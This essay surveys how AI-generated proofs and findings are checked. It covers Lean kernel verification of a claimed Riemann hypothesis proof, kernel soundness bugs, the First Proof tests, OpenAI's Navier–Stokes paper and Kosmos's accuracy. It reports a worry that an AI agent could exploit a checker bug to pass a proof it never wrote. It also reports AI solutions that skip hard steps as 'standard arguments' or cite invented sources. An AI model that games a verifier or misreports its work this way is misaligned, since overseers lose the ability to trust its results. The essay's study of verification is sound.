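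Two programs, Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, independently confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis. The Lean manual calls Comparator the gold standard for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes. Sutherland also found that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 from other libraries that Mathlib needs, were identical to the official copies, so nobody had slipped an altered definition into Mathlib.

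Comparator's guarantee depends on assumptions, including that the sandbox works and that the kernel is correct, according to its documentation on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software. If the challenge itself is wrong, Comparator will confirm that the proof matches the wrong statement.

Checking the list of axioms is as important as checking the statement, because an author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Sutherland found only the three standard axioms.

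A later extension of the proof is less secure. According to Root.cz, Axiom announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to further zeta functions. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles but found that it assumes three results from outside Lean as axioms. Someone still has to check that these match the published theorems. Rute thinks that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. That seems too harsh when the axiom is a well-known theorem copied correctly, but the kernel can't check whether it was.

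### Running several checkers

That leaves the question of whether the proof itself is valid. The official kernel checks every step when the code compiles, but the code runs at the same time and could in principle interfere. The communities therefore also had checkers examine the exported proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file that contains no code to run. Sutherland's log has these results:

| Checker | What it examined | Result |
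|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, second run | Every module separately | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, current version | Full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Every module separately | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Full export | Declined, because of one construction they don't support |
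| Official kernel | Full export | Still running on 22 November |

None of the checkers rejected the proof, but the last two rows don't quite match the communities' statement, which lists both con-ron and the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export by 21 November. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) also reports that the official kernel's run on the full export was still unfinished the following day. Perhaps someone else had completed these runs, or the communities were counting the module-by-module check. The discrepancy makes little difference to the proof, because the official kernel had already accepted every module, but it is a reason to cite the log rather than the summary for exactly which checks ran.

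Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer, so Claude helped to check a proof it had helped to write. This would be worrying if people had to trust the log, but they can repeat the checks themselves. Sutherland published the exported proof with a *hash*, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the file. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on the proof in a few minutes.

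### When the kernel is wrong

All of these programs could still have bugs, and in the summer of 2026 it became clear that the official kernel did. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you always reach 1. The code contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but the disproof was not valid.

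In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account of the bug. The kernel mishandled *nested inductive types*, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction. Anyone who can prove a contradiction in Lean can use it to prove any other statement. The developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

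Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a contradiction that arises outside Lean's kernel. Lean can calculate a result from the definitions, or it can run compiled code, which is faster. The two methods gave different results for one function that extracts part of a text. If the part started at an extremely large position, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code gave the whole original. A proof that used both methods could show that an empty text equals a nonempty one, and derive Fermat's Last Theorem from that.

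When a proof relies on compiled code in this way, Lean adds an axiom to the list of those the proof uses. The Riemann proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it can't depend on this bug. The bug behind the Collatz disproof is harder to guard against, because it was in the kernel that everyone relies on.

The usual protection against a bug in one checker is to run the proof through others. One of these, nanoda, is written in a different language, Rust. Another checker often won't have the same bug. But the checkers all implement the same logic, so if that logic were inconsistent, they would all accept a proof of a false statement. Programmers who work from the same description may also make the same mistakes.

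Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few serious kernel bugs until AI models became good at looking for them. Some of his colleagues worried that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the proof it had been asked for. He had not yet seen an agent do this without being told to. But such an exploit would be hard to find in a proof as long as Alpöge's, so it was reasonable to want a better guarantee before anyone had seen an example.

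### A checker with a proof of its own

Breitner wanted a checker that could not accept a false proof. He began at the end of July by asking Claude to write a version of nanoda that would use set theory to justify each step it took. For instance, if the checker simplified one expression to another, it would also have to prove that both stood for the same set. A bug could then stop the checker from accepting a correct proof, but not make it accept a false one.

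Breitner abandoned the checker, which worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. The set-theoretic expressions became long, and the checker often had to do extra work just to complete its own justifications.

con-leche, which he created next, comes with a proof about the checker itself. Instead of justifying every step again for each theorem, someone proves once that the program is sound. The official kernel and nanoda have no such proof. For lean4lean, Mario Carneiro has been working on one for several years, and in early December there were rumours that AI had finished the theory behind it.

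The soundness proof also shows, assuming set theory, that Lean's logic is consistent. Any such proof has to assume something beyond that logic, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

A more practical weakness is that the soundness proof is about con-leche as a Lean program, but people run a compiled version of it. If the compiler makes a mistake, the compiled program may behave differently from the one in the proof. The text function that Trail of Bits found is an example of such a mismatch. Running nanoda as well helps because it doesn't go through Lean's compiler.

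The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that, within a year, an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Comparator but turn out to be flawed, and that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to discover this. The flaw could be in the statement or in Lean itself.

The Riemann proof hasn't turned out to be such a case. Root.cz reported in early December that people had commented on some terminology and technical points but had not documented any serious error. According to Xataka, Sutherland puts the chance of something strange in the proof at about zero. A flaw would have to get past the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche, or be in two lines of Mathlib that number theorists have examined closely. This is much stronger evidence than most published theorems have.

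### A shorter version

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic published a shorter formal proof that he and his colleagues had produced with Claude. Root.cz reports that it proves the same five theorems in 76,000 lines instead of 17.4 million. It has passed independent checks. The team also released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines.

At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 26 working days to read the short version and 24 years to read the original. The real difference is probably smaller, because shorter code tends to be denser. But the length of the first proof clearly had little to do with how much argument the theorem needs. Running the checkers again and comparing the statements was enough to check the short version, so nobody had to confirm that it follows the long one.

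### A known theorem and ten new ones

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went through similar checks in September 2026. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that Comparator matched the theorem's statement to Mathlib's and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. The Claude agents failed on the first attempt because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded once they had a shared record of which theorems depended on which others, and they also adapted files from Buzzard's project to formalise the theorem. The Next Web reports that the final proof uses 29,500 of their 30,300 intermediate theorems.

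Buzzard compiled the code himself and called the work an extraordinary step, but he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof for about 30 years, so nobody needed the code to find out whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Even if the checkers had missed a flaw in the code, people would still have been right about the theorem.

Almost all the evidence for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes from the formal check. Alpöge released no ordinary-language proof, and no referee had checked the argument. Most mathematicians already thought the hypothesis was true, but they had no other proof to rely on if the code was flawed. The Fermat formalisation still supports the method, because it shows that AI agents can write millions of lines of Lean that reach the intended theorem and pass the same kind of checks.

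OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 fall somewhere in between, since the theorems were new but each came with a manuscript and a formal proof. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's description of how it produced them. An internal version of its Astra model found the solutions for about $2,000 in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then translated each argument into Lean.

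Some of the ten statements take much more work to check than others. One result is about networks in which the line between every two points is given one of k colours. It concerns how many points such a network can have before some three of them must be joined by lines of a single colour. Someone who knows Lean could read a formal version of this fairly quickly. Another result disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about whether certain infinite structures determine the groups they come from. To check that statement, a reader also has to understand the definitions of those structures.

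The formal proofs also cover only the theorems in the code. They don't show that a manuscript explains the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that researchers found the paper and the code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result didn't correspond. thezvi cautions that, although things looked good so far, having Lean proofs doesn't mean that all ten results prove what they are supposed to. Anyone who wants to use one of these theorems is safer starting from the formal statement than from the manuscript's summary of it.

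### What Alpöge reports and what others have confirmed

The communities certify that the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are correct. They don't mention Claude or say how Alpöge found the proof. Most of what is publicly known about that comes from his own four-page note.

According to HeadTopics, Alpöge began serious work on 6 October, tried several approaches, and made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods. He had the generalised version a day later. In the parts of the note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

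Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses something like a derivative, which whole numbers don't have. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude's answer was √X. In a footnote, Alpöge warns that his account of the parts Claude worked out relies on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

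That footnote doesn't weaken the proof, since people can check the code without relying on his account. But it matters to anyone who wants to know what Claude can do. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't give the version of Claude. Alpöge also works for the company that sells Claude, although this doesn't mean his account is wrong.

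The size of the code indicates part of Claude's contribution. Between 6 October and 20 November, 17.4 million lines were written, an average of about 386,000 a day. The Flyspeck team managed about 100 per person per working day, so AI must have written nearly all of the Riemann code. The amount of code doesn't show who came up with the ideas. Alpöge may have helped Claude more or less than he remembers, and the kernel would accept the same proof either way. To find out, people would need to see the record of his conversations with Claude.

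## Checking a machine-written proof in ordinary language

An ordinary-language proof, such as one of OpenAI's 419 manuscripts without a formal version, needs human readers. A sensible procedure puts the cheapest tests first, so that most bad proofs fail before a specialist has spent long on them:

1. Search the literature to see whether the result is new.
2. Test the statement on small cases.
3. Find the few steps that carry the argument.
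4. Give those steps to specialists.
5. Ask for a rewritten version that fills the gaps they found.
6. Formalise whatever is still doubtful.

### Why good writing is no longer a good sign

Terence Tao has pointed out that weak mathematicians used to write badly, so an editor could often dismiss a hopeless proof after a page of undefined terms and careless notation. This shortcut doesn't work for AI-written proofs, because AI systems write well even when the argument is weak.

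AI models write this way partly because people ask them to. In a prompt it supplied for a test in May 2026, OpenAI asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro for careful lemmas and a document that met the standards of the mathematical literature, and told it not to return until it had a complete proof. A model can easily follow the instructions about style and still return an incomplete proof.

The test was part of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research questions that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the referees repeatedly found AI solutions that worked through the routine parts meticulously but hurried past the hardest steps, sometimes saying only that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". Human authors tend to do the opposite, so a reader may take ten careful pages as a sign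 that the author has dealt with the difficulty. In one rejected solution, the system tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, added an unnecessary condition, and spent most of its effort verifying it.

Bad writing is weaker evidence of a bad proof than it used to be. According to First Proof (2026), the best system in the project's October test solved nine problems out of ten, but about a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. An editor who rejected every badly written answer would probably have rejected some correct proofs.

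### Searching for an earlier answer

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

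A literature search would have exposed this mistake, but checking the proofs line by line would not, because the mistake was not in the mathematics. GPT-5 had just shown that it was good at such searches. First Proof's organisers dropped one candidate problem because an AI search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed, although the mathematician who proposed the problem had thought it suitable.

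Finding a similar earlier proof also makes a proof easier to check. One question in First Proof's second batch was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had proved a few years earlier. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his argument. Two of them reused his labels T, B, D and H without citing his paper, which would probably have led to immediate rejection in a human submission, but the referees judged the mathematics sound. A reader who recognises the original can concentrate on the places where the two arguments differ.

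### Testing small cases

Another First Proof question shows how useful a few minutes of arithmetic can be. Suppose each of a company's shareholders independently votes yes with probability p. For which values of p do the yes-voters hold at least a fraction p of the shares with probability at least p, however the shares are divided?

With two equal shareholders and p = 0.6, the yes-voters need 60% of the shares, so both must vote yes. The chance of that is 0.6² = 0.36, which is less than 0.6. The inequality fails in the same way for every p between 1/2 and 1, because p² is less than p. With three equal shareholders and p = 0.4, at least two must vote yes. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, and the inequality fails in the same way for every p between 1/3 and 1/2. A reader can therefore reject an AI system's proof that the inequality holds for every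 p without reading it, however well written it is.

Checking small cases can't settle the remaining values of p. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who posed the question, suspect the inequality may hold for every p up to 1/3, but they could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One AI system proved it for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6.

A reader can test individual steps in the same way. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a deliberately faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof rewrites the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. But at x = 0 the expression equals 1, while the product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the theorem is true, and trying values of x in the theorem would not have revealed the mistake in the proof.

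### Finding the steps that carry the argument

If a problem has resisted experts, a correct solution must overcome whatever stopped them. Jonathan Mattingly and two colleagues wrote a question for the First Proof test about an equation for heat flow with random disturbances. Before the test, he listed the classical methods that fail on the equation and explained that one of its terms is too irregular for them. A reader who knows this can go straight to the part of a proposed proof that handles that term. One AI system overcame the difficulty with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

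Citations need the same careful checking. On the shareholder question, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, presented two key lemmas as consequences of published work. Neither seems to appear in the papers it cited, and the referees found an explicit counterexample to one. Looking up the references would have been enough to raise doubts about the proof. By the referees' count, at least 12 of the 39 solutions in that batch contained a citation that was wrong, was invented or did not support the claim.

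Specialists can then answer a narrow question, such as whether a lemma is true as stated, without judging the whole paper. First Proof also gave its referees a useful rule for sorting the gaps they found. A gap is minor if the referee wouldn't need to see the correction because they are confident that someone in the field could make it. Otherwise it is major.

### How many First Proof solutions were right

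The First Proof project began in February 2026 with ten questions. *First Proof* (2026) set out no formal grading scheme, and the organisers kept the answers encrypted while people tried the problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that AI systems produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten questions, but only two of the proofs were correct.

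OpenAI entered its own attempts and thought that at least five had a high chance of being correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, counted six, including Problem 2. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. The attempts are also little evidence of what the model could do alone, because for some problems people had picked the best of several attempts, as OpenAI acknowledges in *first proof submissions*.

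For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves, with no human help after the start. Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions, and the referees could not fail correct mathematics for bad writing or missing citations. The third batch, in October, used new problems and scored correctness from −1 to 1, with 0.5 counting as correct.

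| Batch | Solved by at least one system | Best single system | OpenAI's public model on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (organisers' own test) | 2 of 10 | Not reported | Not reported |
| June 2026 | 7 of 10 | 7 | 5 |
| October 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 | 7 |

ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several commercial models, was the best system in both graded batches. The rise in scores is encouraging, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against pooling the last two batches because the problems and the scoring changed. The questions were easier to check than most research. Each had a known answer and a human proof of at most 8 pages in June and 12 in October, and the organisers had experts available.

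The negative scores in October were meant to reflect the time people waste reading wrong proofs, while a blank answer scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for the other three systems. Siege, from Anthropic, got three problems right and declined to answer five. MerLean got four right. Humanize, which used an openly available model, got none right, and all its submissions contained major errors. A referee would rather receive Siege's five submissions than ten from a system that never declines to answer, though a higher success rate would be better still.

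### Asking for a rewritten version

Erdős also asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives slightly more than n pairs when n is large, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model produced a counterexample in May 2026.

The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows, so no single set of points can refute it. A disproof has to describe an infinite family of sets and show that the number of pairs keeps growing too fast. This counterexample is therefore a proof like any other, and nobody could check it by measuring distances, as they could with AlphaEvolve's 593 balls. Nine mathematicians checked and rewrote it.

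Rewriting a proof is a stricter test than reading it, because you usually notice when you write down a step you can't justify. An AI system can produce a new version with less effort than a person, and it helps to ask it to state every intermediate result separately, with all its conditions. If the new version replaces a phrase like "by standard arguments" with an actual argument, the proof has improved. If the gap only moves to another lemma, something is probably wrong. But a polished rewrite by the same system isn't an independent check.

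### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast weather. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a *singularity*, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announces a proof that a smooth flow can.

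The official problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, allows four answers. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a repeating pattern. Under statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, some flow breaks down in one of those settings. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In the claimed proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a designed force drives it into a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its energy stays finite.

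Since A has no force and C allows one, both could be true. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof meets the official terms but that most experts care about the version without a force. "The most important problem is unsolved," said Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago. Three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. This doesn't make the proof wrong, but someone who reads only that AI has "solved Navier–Stokes" will think it proved more than it did.

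About 10,000 AI agents took some 88 hours to find the argument, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but struggle to learn from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the manuscript could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

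The Lean code supports the theorem much more strongly than it supports the manuscript. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the manuscript and found places where they differ. One lemma in the manuscript controls the first m derivatives of a function (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result needs m + 5, which makes it weaker, so nobody has formally checked the lemma as the manuscript states it. Elsewhere, the manuscript and the code use different arguments to reach different bounds on a term involving pressure, and neither bound simply follows from the other.

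Because of these differences, a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives has to check the paper's proof of it. The differences don't weaken the formal theorem or show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is.

AI systems can create such differences without warning. When Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT their faulty factorisation and asked for the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. This helps if you only want the theorem, but if you are formalising a doubtful step to check a paper, you have to settle the statement of that step first and then compare the formal argument with the written one.

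The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Less than a day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, had announced a singularity for a frictionless fluid with an outside force. They built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports Buckmaster and Alpöge's allegation that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. It says that it began on 1 September after hearing a rumour and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It also says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

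The theorem holds whoever deserves the credit, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. If they decide they can't, they will also be reluctant to ask those tools to check their proofs.

The forced version of the problem now has a formal proof, while the unforced version remains open. The manuscript still needs ordinary refereeing before anyone relies on its lemmas. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

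### What readers have found in the 722 manuscripts

A month later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, which cover 372 groups of related results. The only withdrawals reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), as of late November, were of the three manuscripts affected by the sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer conditions and a fix to an outdated citation among the changes.

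These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that isn't an error rate, because some of the changes were small and most of the papers have probably had no careful outside reader. It is also unclear who found the problems that led to the first correction. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found them in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's November report credits outside experts.

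Expert opinion is mixed. Andrew Sutherland, who checked the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean code to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Kevin Buzzard went through thirty papers in his own field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant; only one had a formal proof.

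Knowing how often the model failed would help readers estimate how many wrong proofs passed review. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Suppose, for illustration, that the model returned a proof for all 4,000, that 400 were correct, and that a review then caught 95% of the wrong ones. The review would miss 180 wrong proofs, almost a third of everything that passed. The real share could be much lower, because the model may have returned no proof for many problems instead of a wrong one. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would make this estimate less speculative.

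### Expert hours and machine hours

First Proof's figures give a rough estimate of how long experts take to check a proof. Thirty referees met for two days in June to grade 39 solutions of up to 12 pages. If each referee worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours in total, or about 12 hours per solution. By comparison, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost $117 to produce, or about $12 each.

At an hour a page, checking the Navier–Stokes manuscript would take about 166 expert hours, or four working weeks. That estimate is probably too low, because the pages are dense and depend on one another. Formalising the result took Astra 17 hours. For the Kepler conjecture, however, formalising the proof was a far bigger undertaking than refereeing it.

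Formalising is now often the better choice for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true. A person still has to check the formal statement, and OpenAI has not given a price for its 17 hours, so we don't know how much money formalising saves. Anyone who wants to use the method, or a lemma from the middle of the paper, still needs human readers.

### AI systems as referees

People can also ask an AI system to read a proof, which costs much less than asking a specialist, but early results give reason for caution. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges with human experts on university-level proofs and found that several scored proofs too high. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, gave average scores up to 0.36 above the experts', on a scale where human graders gave the best AI solver 0.91. Newer models may well do better.

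Research proofs are a harder test, and few have reliable grades. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test from 16 proofs in First Proof's second batch that human referees had already graded, 13 as flawed and three as correct. A judge that rejected every proof would be right 81% of the time, so accuracy needs to be measured separately on flawed and correct proofs. With only three correct proofs, each wrong rejection raises the rate of wrong rejections by 33 percentage points.

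A panel of AI judges can also look more unanimous than it is. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof attempt that went to three models. Two found real mathematical flaws. The third returned a technical error, which the software recorded as a rejection. That is safer than recording it as an approval, but the stored result looked the same as three independent judgements against the proof.

AI referees seem more useful when people ask them a specific question. Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT that they were worried about one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper and asked it to find any mismatch with the Lean code. In 3 minutes 24 seconds, ChatGPT identified the extra derivative and cited the line numbers in the code and the page in the paper, so anyone can check its answer.

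Neither an approval nor a rejection without reasons gives the reader anything comparable to check. Melissa Lee of Monash University asked another version of ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results among the 722. It called the result "a serious hallucination" and warned against citing it without a complete expert audit. That verdict may be correct, but a specialist would find the number of the first line that fails much more useful.

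## Checking empirical findings made by AI systems

A specialist with enough time can find the step that fails in a wrong proof, but an empirical report can reach a false conclusion without containing a faulty step. Suppose an AI system analyses a trial and reports that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points. The code may be correct and the statistics suitable, but if the monitor on the drug ward read 5 points too low, the drug had no effect, and rereading the report won't reveal the mistake.

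A proof assistant's kernel can determine whether a formal proof is valid because the file contains the whole proof and the rules never change. An experiment's file contains only what somebody recorded, so people have to go back to whatever was measured to check the rest.

Researchers can also go wrong by choosing their analysis after they have seen the data. If a drug has no effect and they test 20 unrelated outcomes, with a 5% risk of a false positive on each, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect". A report that mentions only that outcome can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true. AI systems make the problem worse because they make it easy to run many more analyses. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system from the company Edison Scientific that performs an average of 166 data analyses in one run. If each tested for an effect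 that didn't exist, about eight would look significant at the same 5% risk.

### Five checks

Someone who wants to rely on an empirical finding can work through these checks:

1. Trace each claim to the data or the publication behind it.
2. Rerun the code and see whether it gives the same numbers.
3. Test the claim on data that the system never saw.
4. Ask an independent group to repeat the experiment.
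5. Find out whether anyone already knew the result, including people who haven't published it.

The first two usually take hours or days, while the fourth can take as long as the original study. A literature search is quick and can be done at any point, but it covers only part of the fifth.

A result from Kosmos shows how much each check can establish. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal. Its agents then analyse the data and read papers for up to 12 hours, sharing results through a common record. Kosmos then writes three or four reports. Each statement in them cites either a paper or the code for an analysis, which makes the first check easy.

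In this case the data came from 17 mice. In 11 of them, researchers had switched on nerve cells that help control body temperature. They then let six of those mice cool down and kept the other five warm. Only the cooled mice had smaller brain injuries than the untreated ones. Kosmos had to explain this difference using measurements of chemicals in the mice's brains. It concluded that cooled brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which takes less energy than making new ones.

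The researchers had already done their own analysis, and it agreed almost perfectly with Kosmos's on how much the 15 main chemicals had changed. This is strong evidence that Kosmos analysed the data correctly, but not that other mice would respond in the same way, because both analyses used the same 17 mice. Holding back a third of them would have left only about two per group for testing the claim later, so the third check would need new animals.

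Rerunning the code also can't supply a measurement that nobody made. The researchers sampled each brain once, so the data show the amount of each chemical but not how fast the brain was making it. That amount can stay the same while the brain is making the chemical, if the chemical is removed or used up just as fast. Mitchener's team accepts that Kosmos could not definitively rule out new production.

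The example also shows why the fifth check has to include unpublished work. The people who supplied the data had already made the finding, but the original study was not yet public when Kosmos ran, so a literature search would have suggested that the finding was new.

### How often Kosmos is right

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to test 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

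| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The synthesis statements interpret the results, so they are often the reason for reading the report, but they are the least reliable. Their reliability is also the least well measured, because there were only 19 of them. The true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about a third to almost four-fifths.

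Errors also compound when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on one statement of each type, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three statements are right is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%.

One reason to treat 79.4% as a rough figure is that Edison's own team chose the three reports. The team calls them representative, but a random choice would have been better. The study also has no human reports for comparison. Human findings are often wrong too. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and got statistically significant results in 36% of them, while 97% of the original studies had reported significant results. That was a harder test than the one used on Kosmos, though, because it used new participants.

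Checking the findings of a Kosmos run takes much longer than the run itself. Mitchener's team assumes that an expert needs two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At those rates, repeating the 55 analyses and reading one paper for each of the 28 literature claims would take 117 hours, or almost three working weeks, not counting any checks of the synthesis. Even so, this is far less than the time needed to do the research from scratch, which the academic groups who worked with Kosmos estimated at about six months for a full run.

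### Hypotheses and papers

Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses but doesn't do experiments or analyse their results. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) tested it on a question that biologists had taken years to answer in the laboratory. Certain pieces of DNA travel between bacteria in virus-like shells, and the biologists wanted to know how the same pieces reach many different species. They had found that the shells pick up tails from various viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria a shell can enter. The system ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses, although the biologists had not published it.

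This is a good way to test a hypothesis generator, because the answer already exists but the system can't simply look it up. But the system may have had a good hint. José Penadés told New Scientist in 2025 that the pieces of the answer had already been published and that the system had put them together. A single question also can't show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right, which a laboratory needs to know if it has to test every suggestion.

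Other systems write whole papers. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana submitted three manuscripts by its AI Scientist-v2 for blind review at a machine-learning workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) think that such acceptances are weak evidence, because papers are cheap to generate and a developer can submit many and report only the successes. They also conclude from the NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions, that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

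They therefore sought better-informed judges by giving the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and having the original authors grade the results. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model credit, computing power for experiments and web access, and they did all the engineering without human help. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

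The agents started with ideas close to the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated. When they saw no effect, they reported that there was none. This is a serious mistake with little data, because something that happens in one case out of 20 will be missing from a set of ten cases 60% of the time.

Rerunning the agents' code would have exposed little of this, because the weakness was in the choice of data. AI reviewers caught more, raising many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times and never received an acceptance, but they responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

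R&D World reports that Claude Science, which Anthropic released in June 2026, includes a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations before the user sees the results. Such an agent could catch many of the errors in the first two rows of the Kosmos table. But the agents in the two shadowed projects already had the criticism they needed and still failed to redesign the study.

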